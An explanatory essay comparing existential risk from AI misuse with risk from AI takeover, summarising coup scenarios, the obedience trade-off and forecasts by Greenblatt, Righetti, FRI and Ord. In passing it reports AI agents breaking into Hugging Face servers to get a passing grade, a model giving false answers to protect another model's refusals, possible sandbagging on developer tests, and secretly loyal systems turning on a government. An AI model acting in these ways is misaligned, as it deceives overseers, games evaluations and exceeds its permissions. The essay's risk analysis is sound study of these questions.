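One person who directs 100 agents commands something like an organisation, and arresting him might not stop it. Fake reviews are very far from an existential catastrophe, and the agents ran on a small model. The link to existential risk is indirect. If capable agents can already find each other and divide up work, a malicious person could give them a lasting common aim, which the agents of 2026 did not seem to have.

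### A few people with the strongest models

A would-be dictator normally needs soldiers, police and officials to obey him, and he can fail if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. A leader could replace these people with AI systems that are loyal to him alone. Insiders at an AI company could build a secret loyalty to themselves into systems that an army later adopts, or keep the most capable models for their own use until they were strong enough to seize power.

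In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. If a misaligned AI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity, then so would the people who controlled an equally powerful obedient one. Developers are also the best placed to misuse such an AI, because they know how to retrain a model that would otherwise refuse, and a government could force them to do so.

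Insiders who did this would be to blame, and the disaster would belong under misuse, though not under individual misuse.

A secret loyalty would look much like misalignment from the outside. Suppose an army's AI systems passed every test and then turned against the government. Investigators might take months to establish whether the systems had acted on their own or on the instructions of a programmer who had since taken over as president. In the second case, the systems would have betrayed the government by obeying the programmer.

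Fear of one risk could also lead people to cause the other. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin imagines a company that secretly builds an obedient superintelligence. The company worries that a rival will do the same, so it seizes control of the world and sets up a government devoted to preventing AI takeover. That government becomes permanent and oppressive.

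Martin compares three ways in which human decisions about AI could end in existential catastrophe:

| | How plausible | How severe |
|---|---|---|
| War | Moderate | High |
| Permanent totalitarian rule | Low | Moderate to high |
| Gradual decay of society | High | Moderate to low |

He considers war the biggest threat overall. Wars have often made new technologies destructive, and he can describe specific ways AI might start or worsen one, such as through new weapons and automated command systems. He thinks one scenario from the third group may be a comparable threat. In it, cheap AI-designed weapons spread to millions of people and terrorists attack almost continuously, which is individual misuse on a huge scale.

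Martin describes his ratings as his own first impressions. He also assumes that AI systems mostly do what people want, so his ranking can't show that war is a greater danger than AI takeover. His war category also mixes misuse with malfunction. In one of his scenarios, a Russian AI monitoring system malfunctions during an exercise, and NATO, alarmed, strikes first. Martin classes this as misuse because people made the decisions, although nobody planned the false alarm.

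Misuse as a whole can therefore be a large existential risk even if individual misuse is a small one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the risk is 0.1% from individuals, 2% from coups, 3% from wars and 4% from loss of control. Loss of control is then forty times as great a risk as individual misuse, but total misuse is a greater risk still, at 5.1%.

### Does obedience trade one risk for the other?

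Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that making AI do what people want lowers the risk of takeover but raises the risk of misuse. An AI system that doesn't reliably follow instructions is of little use to a tyrant. If a plan has 20 steps and the AI follows its orders with 90% reliability at each one, the whole plan goes as intended only 12% of the time, compared with 82% at 99% reliability. The same training improves reliability whether the plan is to cure a disease or to overthrow a parliament.

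Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that these refusals are easy to get around or remove, and that the model remains helpful without them.

In theory, developers could avoid the trade-off by building an AI that served everyone's interests, since it would have nobody to oppress. But whoever had access to the model could use the same techniques to make it serve someone in particular.

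A model with a firm aim of its own to resist misuse would be harder for a would-be dictator to use as a weapon, but it would also be harder for an honest developer to correct if its values needed changing. Mythos Preview gave a small example in the grading experiment by Lynch and colleagues, where it often gave false answers to protect another model's refusals.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the trade-off can be avoided. Whoever owns it, an AI with a limited goal that it can finish has less reason to seek power than one with an open-ended goal. Partial obedience could be enough to prevent a takeover but too little for a complicated misuse, although it could also leave both risks in place. They put more hope in rules and institutions, because slowing the race between companies, requiring independent risk assessments and making developers liable for harm would probably reduce both risks.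 They admit that much of this is speculative, and they are writing about future systems that surpass people at virtually every intellectual task.

A different trade-off is between kinds of misuse. If companies stop publishing their models' parameters, a lone attacker has fewer models to misuse, but fewer people then control the most capable AI, which makes a coup easier. Someone who worries only about individual misuse will see the benefit of this policy but overlook the added risk of a coup.

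### Should the distinction go?

In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposed abandoning the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that when AI was only a tool, a person had to use it to do harm. Misusing an agent mostly means telling it to act on its own, and what follows could look the same as if the agent had chosen the goal itself.

The defences against misuse and loss of control also overlap. A company needs much the same tools to monitor its models for signs that they are resisting human control as it does to monitor its users for signs of crime. A model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power poses a similar problem to one in which somebody has planted a hidden trigger.

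Ngo also thinks that the usual categories mislead governments, because the word "misuse" covers very different people. Publishing powerful models looks reckless if the danger is terrorists with biological weapons, but it may help everybody else prepare a defence if the danger is a state weapons programme, which will have powerful AI anyway. He suggests thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders could oppose such a group without knowing whether the people or the AI systems were in charge.

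This works well for the army whose systems turn against the government. It works less well for a lone attacker who wants everyone dead, since he isn't trying to gain power over anyone. It also fits poorly with agents like those that attacked Hugging Face to get a passing grade.

Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* objects to a similar division of existential risk ("x-risk"). He writes that calling a disaster an "accident" makes it sound unforeseeable, which excuses developers who ignored an obvious danger. He adds that "misuse" suggests a villain, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects most of the risk to resemble climate change, where many people each add a little to everyone's danger in return for a large benefit to themselves. On this view, competition between companies is more to blame than any one person or machine.

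Several readers replied that they still needed to distinguish an AI that kills everyone because its owners wanted it to from one that kills everyone against its owners' wishes. One found that newcomers kept assuming he meant the first, even after he repeatedly explained that he meant the second. Another would count it as an accident if a man tried to become dictator but couldn't control his AI, because the man's intentions don't affect the outcome if the AI doesn't follow them.

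Choosing a remedy is also harder without the distinction between misuse and loss of control. The threat of prison may deter a person considering releasing a destructive agent, but it won't deter an agent that nobody meant to make destructive. A perfect method of making AI obey would prevent loss of control but might make misuse easier.

Krueger's point about blame and Ngo's point about actors can both be met by keeping the distinction and asking a second question alongside it, about who has the AI:

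| | The AI does what they want | The AI pursues something else |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or a small group** | A downloaded agent kills people on its owner's orders | A criminal's retrained model turns hostile and spreads |
| **A company or government** | Insiders use loyal AI systems to seize power | AI systems take over from inside the company |

The claim that individual misuse is the smaller existential risk compares the top-left cell of this table with the right-hand column. Many estimates instead compare the whole left-hand column with the right-hand one, so they include coups and wars, which the claim does not cover.

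## How do researchers and forecasters weigh the two risks?

Few people have estimated both risks in the same units. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, did so in 2025 while considering whether it would be bad to publish the parameters of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that such open-weight models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards were that capable. This figure is a probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, so the actual number could be close to zero in most years and enormous in one.

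Greenblatt also put the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected deaths from takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 1.6 billion deaths, or about 1,600 times the one million that, by his figures, ten years of the open-weight models would cause.

### Where Greenblatt's figures come from

For misuse, Greenblatt starts from COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks the open-weight models would raise the chance of a pandemic like that by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the other 70,000 of the 100,000 expected deaths have to come from a higher chance or from worse pandemics. To take an invented example, a 0.15% chance of 30 million deaths adds 45,000 a year, and a 0.01% chance of 550 million deaths adds 55,000. More than half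 of the expected deaths would then come from an event that would happen once in 10,000 years.

He considers the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One well-publicised attack could also inspire others, as mass shootings do.

Greenblatt has separately guessed that about half of all living people would die in a takeover, and that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction. With a 30% chance of takeover, the first guess implies a 15% risk of death from takeover, which leaves 5 percentage points of his 20% for other causes of death. The second implies a 7.5% chance of extinction through takeover.

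The 1,600-fold ratio depends heavily on the 30%, which he doesn't try to justify in his argument about open-weight models. If the deaths are scaled down in proportion to the chance of takeover, the comparison with one million deaths from misuse becomes:

| Chance of takeover | Expected deaths | Ratio to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.64 billion | 1,640 |
| 1% | 55 million | 55 |
| 0.1% | 5.5 million | 5.5 |

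Takeover and misuse would cause equal expected deaths if the probability of takeover were about 0.02%, or one in 5,500. Greenblatt's estimate of that probability could therefore be a thousand times too high, and takeover would still cause more expected deaths. His estimate for misuse could also be too low, and he expects the risk to rise as models get better at helping amateurs and eventually at designing new weapons.

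Only the very worst pandemics in his estimate would count as existential catastrophes, while an AI takeover would count even if it killed nobody. Takeover therefore looks even worse relative to misuse, unless the worst pandemics are much more likely than he thinks.

### Why he would not campaign against open-weight models

What to do about open-weight models depends on how much publishing them changes the risk of takeover. The ratio alone isn't enough to decide this, because it compares the extra deaths from publishing with the whole risk of takeover. If publishing reduced the chance of takeover from 30% to 29.98%, it would save about as many lives as it took. An increase of the same size would make the total harm about twice that of the extra deaths alone.

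Greenblatt thinks publishing reduces the chance. Safety researchers outside the AI companies can retrain an open-weight model, study it without its refusals and examine its internal workings. Open-weight models also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He acknowledges that they might help outsiders build more capable AI, which he thinks is probably bad.

Without this benefit, he would consider the releases harmful. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, and he doubts that the other benefits of open-weight models are that large. He describes publishing them as accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk, and he wouldn't campaign for their release.

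But he thinks people who worry most about takeover shouldn't campaign against publishing model weights either, because publishing probably reduces takeover risk and opposing it would start a damaging political fight with the many people who like open-weight models. He would still press developers to test their models properly, keep virology out of the training data, support screening of DNA orders and honour their own safety policies.

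He would probably change his mind about the releases once a model could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could survive and copy itself without human help. At that point, publishing a model could contribute directly to loss of control. He would also be more opposed to releasing models that greatly sped up the development of new biological weapons. Even then, he isn't sure campaigning would be worthwhile, since he expects most companies and governments to stop publishing such models anyway.

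Readers challenged several steps of this argument. One had found little evidence that safety researchers used the largest open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers mostly used much smaller models, which become dangerous later and are cheaper to train without biology data. If so, publishing only small models would provide most of the research benefit. Greenblatt replied that larger models would become more useful as the tools for studying them improved, but agreed that this was uncertain. The objection is serious because his case for tolerating the deaths depends on the research benefit of publishing large models.

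Another reader doubted that many terrorists try to kill as many people as possible. The security expert Bruce Schneier once held a contest for plots that would do great damage with few resources. He received many entries, yet terrorists rarely attempt such plots. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk but thought a few competent attempts would be enough to justify his low probabilities. Someone else thought 0.1% a year was too low.

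A different objection was that a dangerous model might deliberately do badly on its developer's tests. The developer would publish it, and it could then spread beyond anyone's control. Publishing would then cause the takeover that Greenblatt hopes it will help prevent. Another reader thought some people should oppose the releases now so that others would listen to them after a disaster.

### How likely is an AI-assisted epidemic?

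More detailed estimates of misuse are broadly compatible with Greenblatt's. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modelled attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus. He multiplied six quantities, including how many people have the relevant training, how many of them could make a virus, how many would try and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic.

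Righetti then asked what would change if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic from an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1%, and that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, he estimated 50,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% interval from 3,000 to 984,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, reviewed the work. Their median estimate for the case without new viruses was 8,000 deaths a year.

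Righetti puts the chance of an epidemic at about ten times the 0.1% in Greenblatt's calculation, but his central estimate of deaths per epidemic is 2.5 million, about a twelfth of Greenblatt's 30 million, so the two differences nearly cancel out. Even if misuse killed a million people a year, slightly more than the top of Righetti's widest interval, the total over a decade would be ten million, less than a hundredth of Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from takeover and other sources.

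Righetti's range for deaths in an epidemic ends at 10 million, about 0.1% of humanity. His model can therefore help decide how much to spend on preventing attacks, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an attack could cause an existential catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put similar questions to a larger group. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. At those rates, the chance of at least one such epidemic over ten years would be about 3% in the first case and 14% in the second.

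The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the median yearly risk would be 1.25%. It would fall to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and DNA manufacturers had to screen customers and orders.

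Greenblatt's advice has a real drawback here, because the safeguards the experts considered included keeping the most advanced models closed. DNA screening would still work against someone with an open-weight model, because they would still have to obtain the DNA. But the study doesn't show that screening alone would reduce the risk to 0.4%.

### Asking researchers to divide up the risk

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked researchers how an existential catastrophe caused by AI would be most likely to happen. They had sent their questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 replies. The researchers were to assume that the catastrophe had occurred and divide the probability among five scenarios and "other":

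- A single hostile AI quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world.
- Several AI systems that training has accidentally made power-seeking take control from people.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want, and people gradually lose influence.
- A war that AI made possible or worse causes the catastrophe.
- One or more people deliberately misuse AI outside such a war.

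The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". By this measure, misuse was about as likely a cause as any one kind of takeover. But when Clarke and colleagues added up each person's figures for the first three scenarios, which all involve AI systems gaining control at people's expense, the median total was 50%. That makes takeover four or five times as likely a cause as misuse. "Misuse" also covered misuse by governments, companies and insiders, so individual misuse would account for only part of its share.

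Scott Alexander wrote in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) that the result surprised him. He would have expected war and misuse to rank higher, since people could destroy the world with AI before the more futuristic dangers arrived. He also noted that policy researchers were slightly more worried about war and misuse, while technical researchers were more worried about failing to control AI, so the result may partly reflect who replied. By 2026 he was arguing that the danger from individuals would probably give governments more warning.

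Respondents disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. Respondents typically rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds on a fair die).

The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers answered it two years before ChatGPT and long before AI agents were breaking into companies. A more recent survey, of 59 people attending a summit on existential risk in February 2026, found a median chance of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That figure isn't broken down by cause, but 43 of the 59 wanted more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power, while the group leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI takeover.

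The attendees were judging where additional effort would help, so their preference doesn't mean they considered takeover by AI less likely. A large problem can already have more people working on it. One respondent wanted less spent on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it. The attendees were also a selected group, and some had read essays about human power grabs before answering.

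### Ord and the persuasion tournament

The philosopher Toby Ord published some of the best-known estimates of existential risk in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the following century at one in 10 for AI that doesn't share human values, about one in 30 for engineered pathogens, and one in six for all causes combined.

In 2022, FRI used a more structured method, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers. Hadshar summarises the forecasts about AI, and Williams covers those about pathogens in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* In the table, "experts" are specialists in the risk concerned, "catastrophe" means that more than 10% of people die within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 remain.

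| | AI | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% |
| Experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% |
| Experts, catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% |

In every row, AI is the greater risk. Ord and the experts considered it about three times as likely as engineered pathogens to destroy humanity, and the superforecasters considered it 38 times as likely.

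The tournament also provides a rough test of the claim's first premise, that people recover from whatever an individual can do. The superforecasters' medians for extinction and catastrophe suggest that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, but only one engineered pandemic in 80. That fits the view that a pandemic leaves survivors and a hostile AI might not. The experts' medians do not fit it, because they imply that extinction would follow one AI catastrophe in four and one engineered pandemic in three.

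Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and FRI had recruited some participants because of their interest in existential risk. Their median is therefore weak evidence against the premise, though it shows that some people who study pandemics don't accept it.

Most of the pathogen risk may also come from states. The superforecasters expected an average of 0.15 state attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, compared with 0.038 such attacks by individuals and other non-state groups. If non-state attackers accounted for the same fifth of the extinction risk, their share would be about 0.002%, or roughly 1/190 of the superforecasters' figure for AI. The proportion may not hold for extinction, since a state has more to lose from a disease it can't control.

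The median biorisk expert expected no attack of this size by 2050, from states or anyone else. That is hard to reconcile with a 1% chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of other routes, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose. If so, part of the pathogen risk they estimated is a risk of AI takeover.

The superforecasters' low figures for AI partly reflected doubt that very advanced AI would arrive in time. When FRI asked a subset of them to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Some forecasters argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, while others replied that it might need to succeed only once.

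Alexander, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction at 33%, asks in *The Extinction Tournament* whether poor incentives could explain the low numbers. FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so it rewarded people partly for predicting what the other participants would say. People who were good at this tended to give lower risk estimates. They might have better judgement in general, or just know their colleagues well.

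### Why the figures can't simply be ranked

The estimates above cover very different disasters. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, has another definition again:

| Estimate | What counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, epidemics | More than 100,000 deaths | One year |
| MIT, catastrophic harm | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in damage or severe intangible harm | 2025 to 2030 |
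| Tournament, catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | Until 2100 |
| Tournament, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Until 2100 |
| Ord | Loss of humanity's long-term potential | Until 2120 |

The tournament's minimum death toll for a catastrophe is 8,200 times the minimum in the epidemic study. Comparing estimates that cover different periods can also be misleading. An epidemic risk of 1.5% a year, if it lasted for a century, would mean a 78% chance of at least one epidemic, compared with Ord's 3.3% for engineered pathogens over the same period. Nearly all of those epidemics would be far too small to threaten humanity's survival.

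The scenarios also overlap. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that experts in the MIT survey gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes misalignment and deception as well as weapons development and hacking. The use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks also appears separately among the top five risks, so the figures for these two categories can't be read as separate estimates of loss of control and misuse.

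The Forecasting Research Institute's newest forecasts don't separate the two risks either. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing the deaths of more than 10% of people by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the experts attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of that many deaths to AI. These estimates could include both a person using AI to create a plague and an AI creating one for its own ends.

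The same experts also forecast smaller disasters, those that kill at least 50 people or cost at least $100 billion. They most often expected these to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon. This ranking is a poor guide to existential risk because an infrastructure failure that kills 50 people may have no larger version that threatens everyone.

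In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), computer scientist Boaz Barak considers what might go wrong with AI over the next decade or so. If AI turns out very badly, he would bet on a combination of problems, which he calls a "hot mess". He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, but is less sure about biology. He also thinks that today's models misbehave in ways connected with their assigned tasks, rather than secretly pursuing unrelated goals.

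In one of Barak's examples, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and restricts the best models to AI laboratories and national security. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side strikes first because it thinks its advantage won't last. The war might not have happened without the terrorists' attack, so a forecaster could reasonably count this as misuse, as war or as both.

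No one has a track record of predicting existential catastrophes, and forecasts about AI's effects on biology have already been wrong in both directions. Most participants in the FRI epidemic study thought AI would not match the top virologists on the laboratory test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. In the laboratory trial with novices, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help.

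Individual estimates of the total risk differ even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero. The average of these two estimates, about 50%, would misrepresent both views.

### Doubting both risks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on such probabilities. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of extinction by AI have neither kind of support.

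The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. It predicts that AI will transform society, but over decades, because businesses and institutions take a long time to adopt new technology. It argues that an AI system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone let it make important decisions, which would give people time to find its faults. It treats catastrophic misalignment as speculative.

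In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take misuse seriously but doubt that the model is the best place to stop it. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they put more trust in defences such as email filters. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who has powerful AI, since restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and can fail all at once.

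The incidents of 2026 support part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents within days by ordinary means, and the damage was limited. But those agents got into its servers without permission, so gradually giving AI more responsibility would not have stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to misuse also works better for fraud than for biology, where a single failure could start a pandemic.

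If they are right, both existential risks are small and it matters less which is greater. Someone fairly sure that they are right might still give takeover most of the weight. Suppose a reader is 95% confident in their view that takeover won't happen and gives the remaining 5% to Greenblatt's estimate of a 30% chance. The chance of takeover is then 1.5%. With deaths scaled as before, the expected deaths from takeover would still be about 80 times those from ten years of the misuse Greenblatt describes. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to this calculation too, since the 1.5% has no sound basis if the 30% has none.
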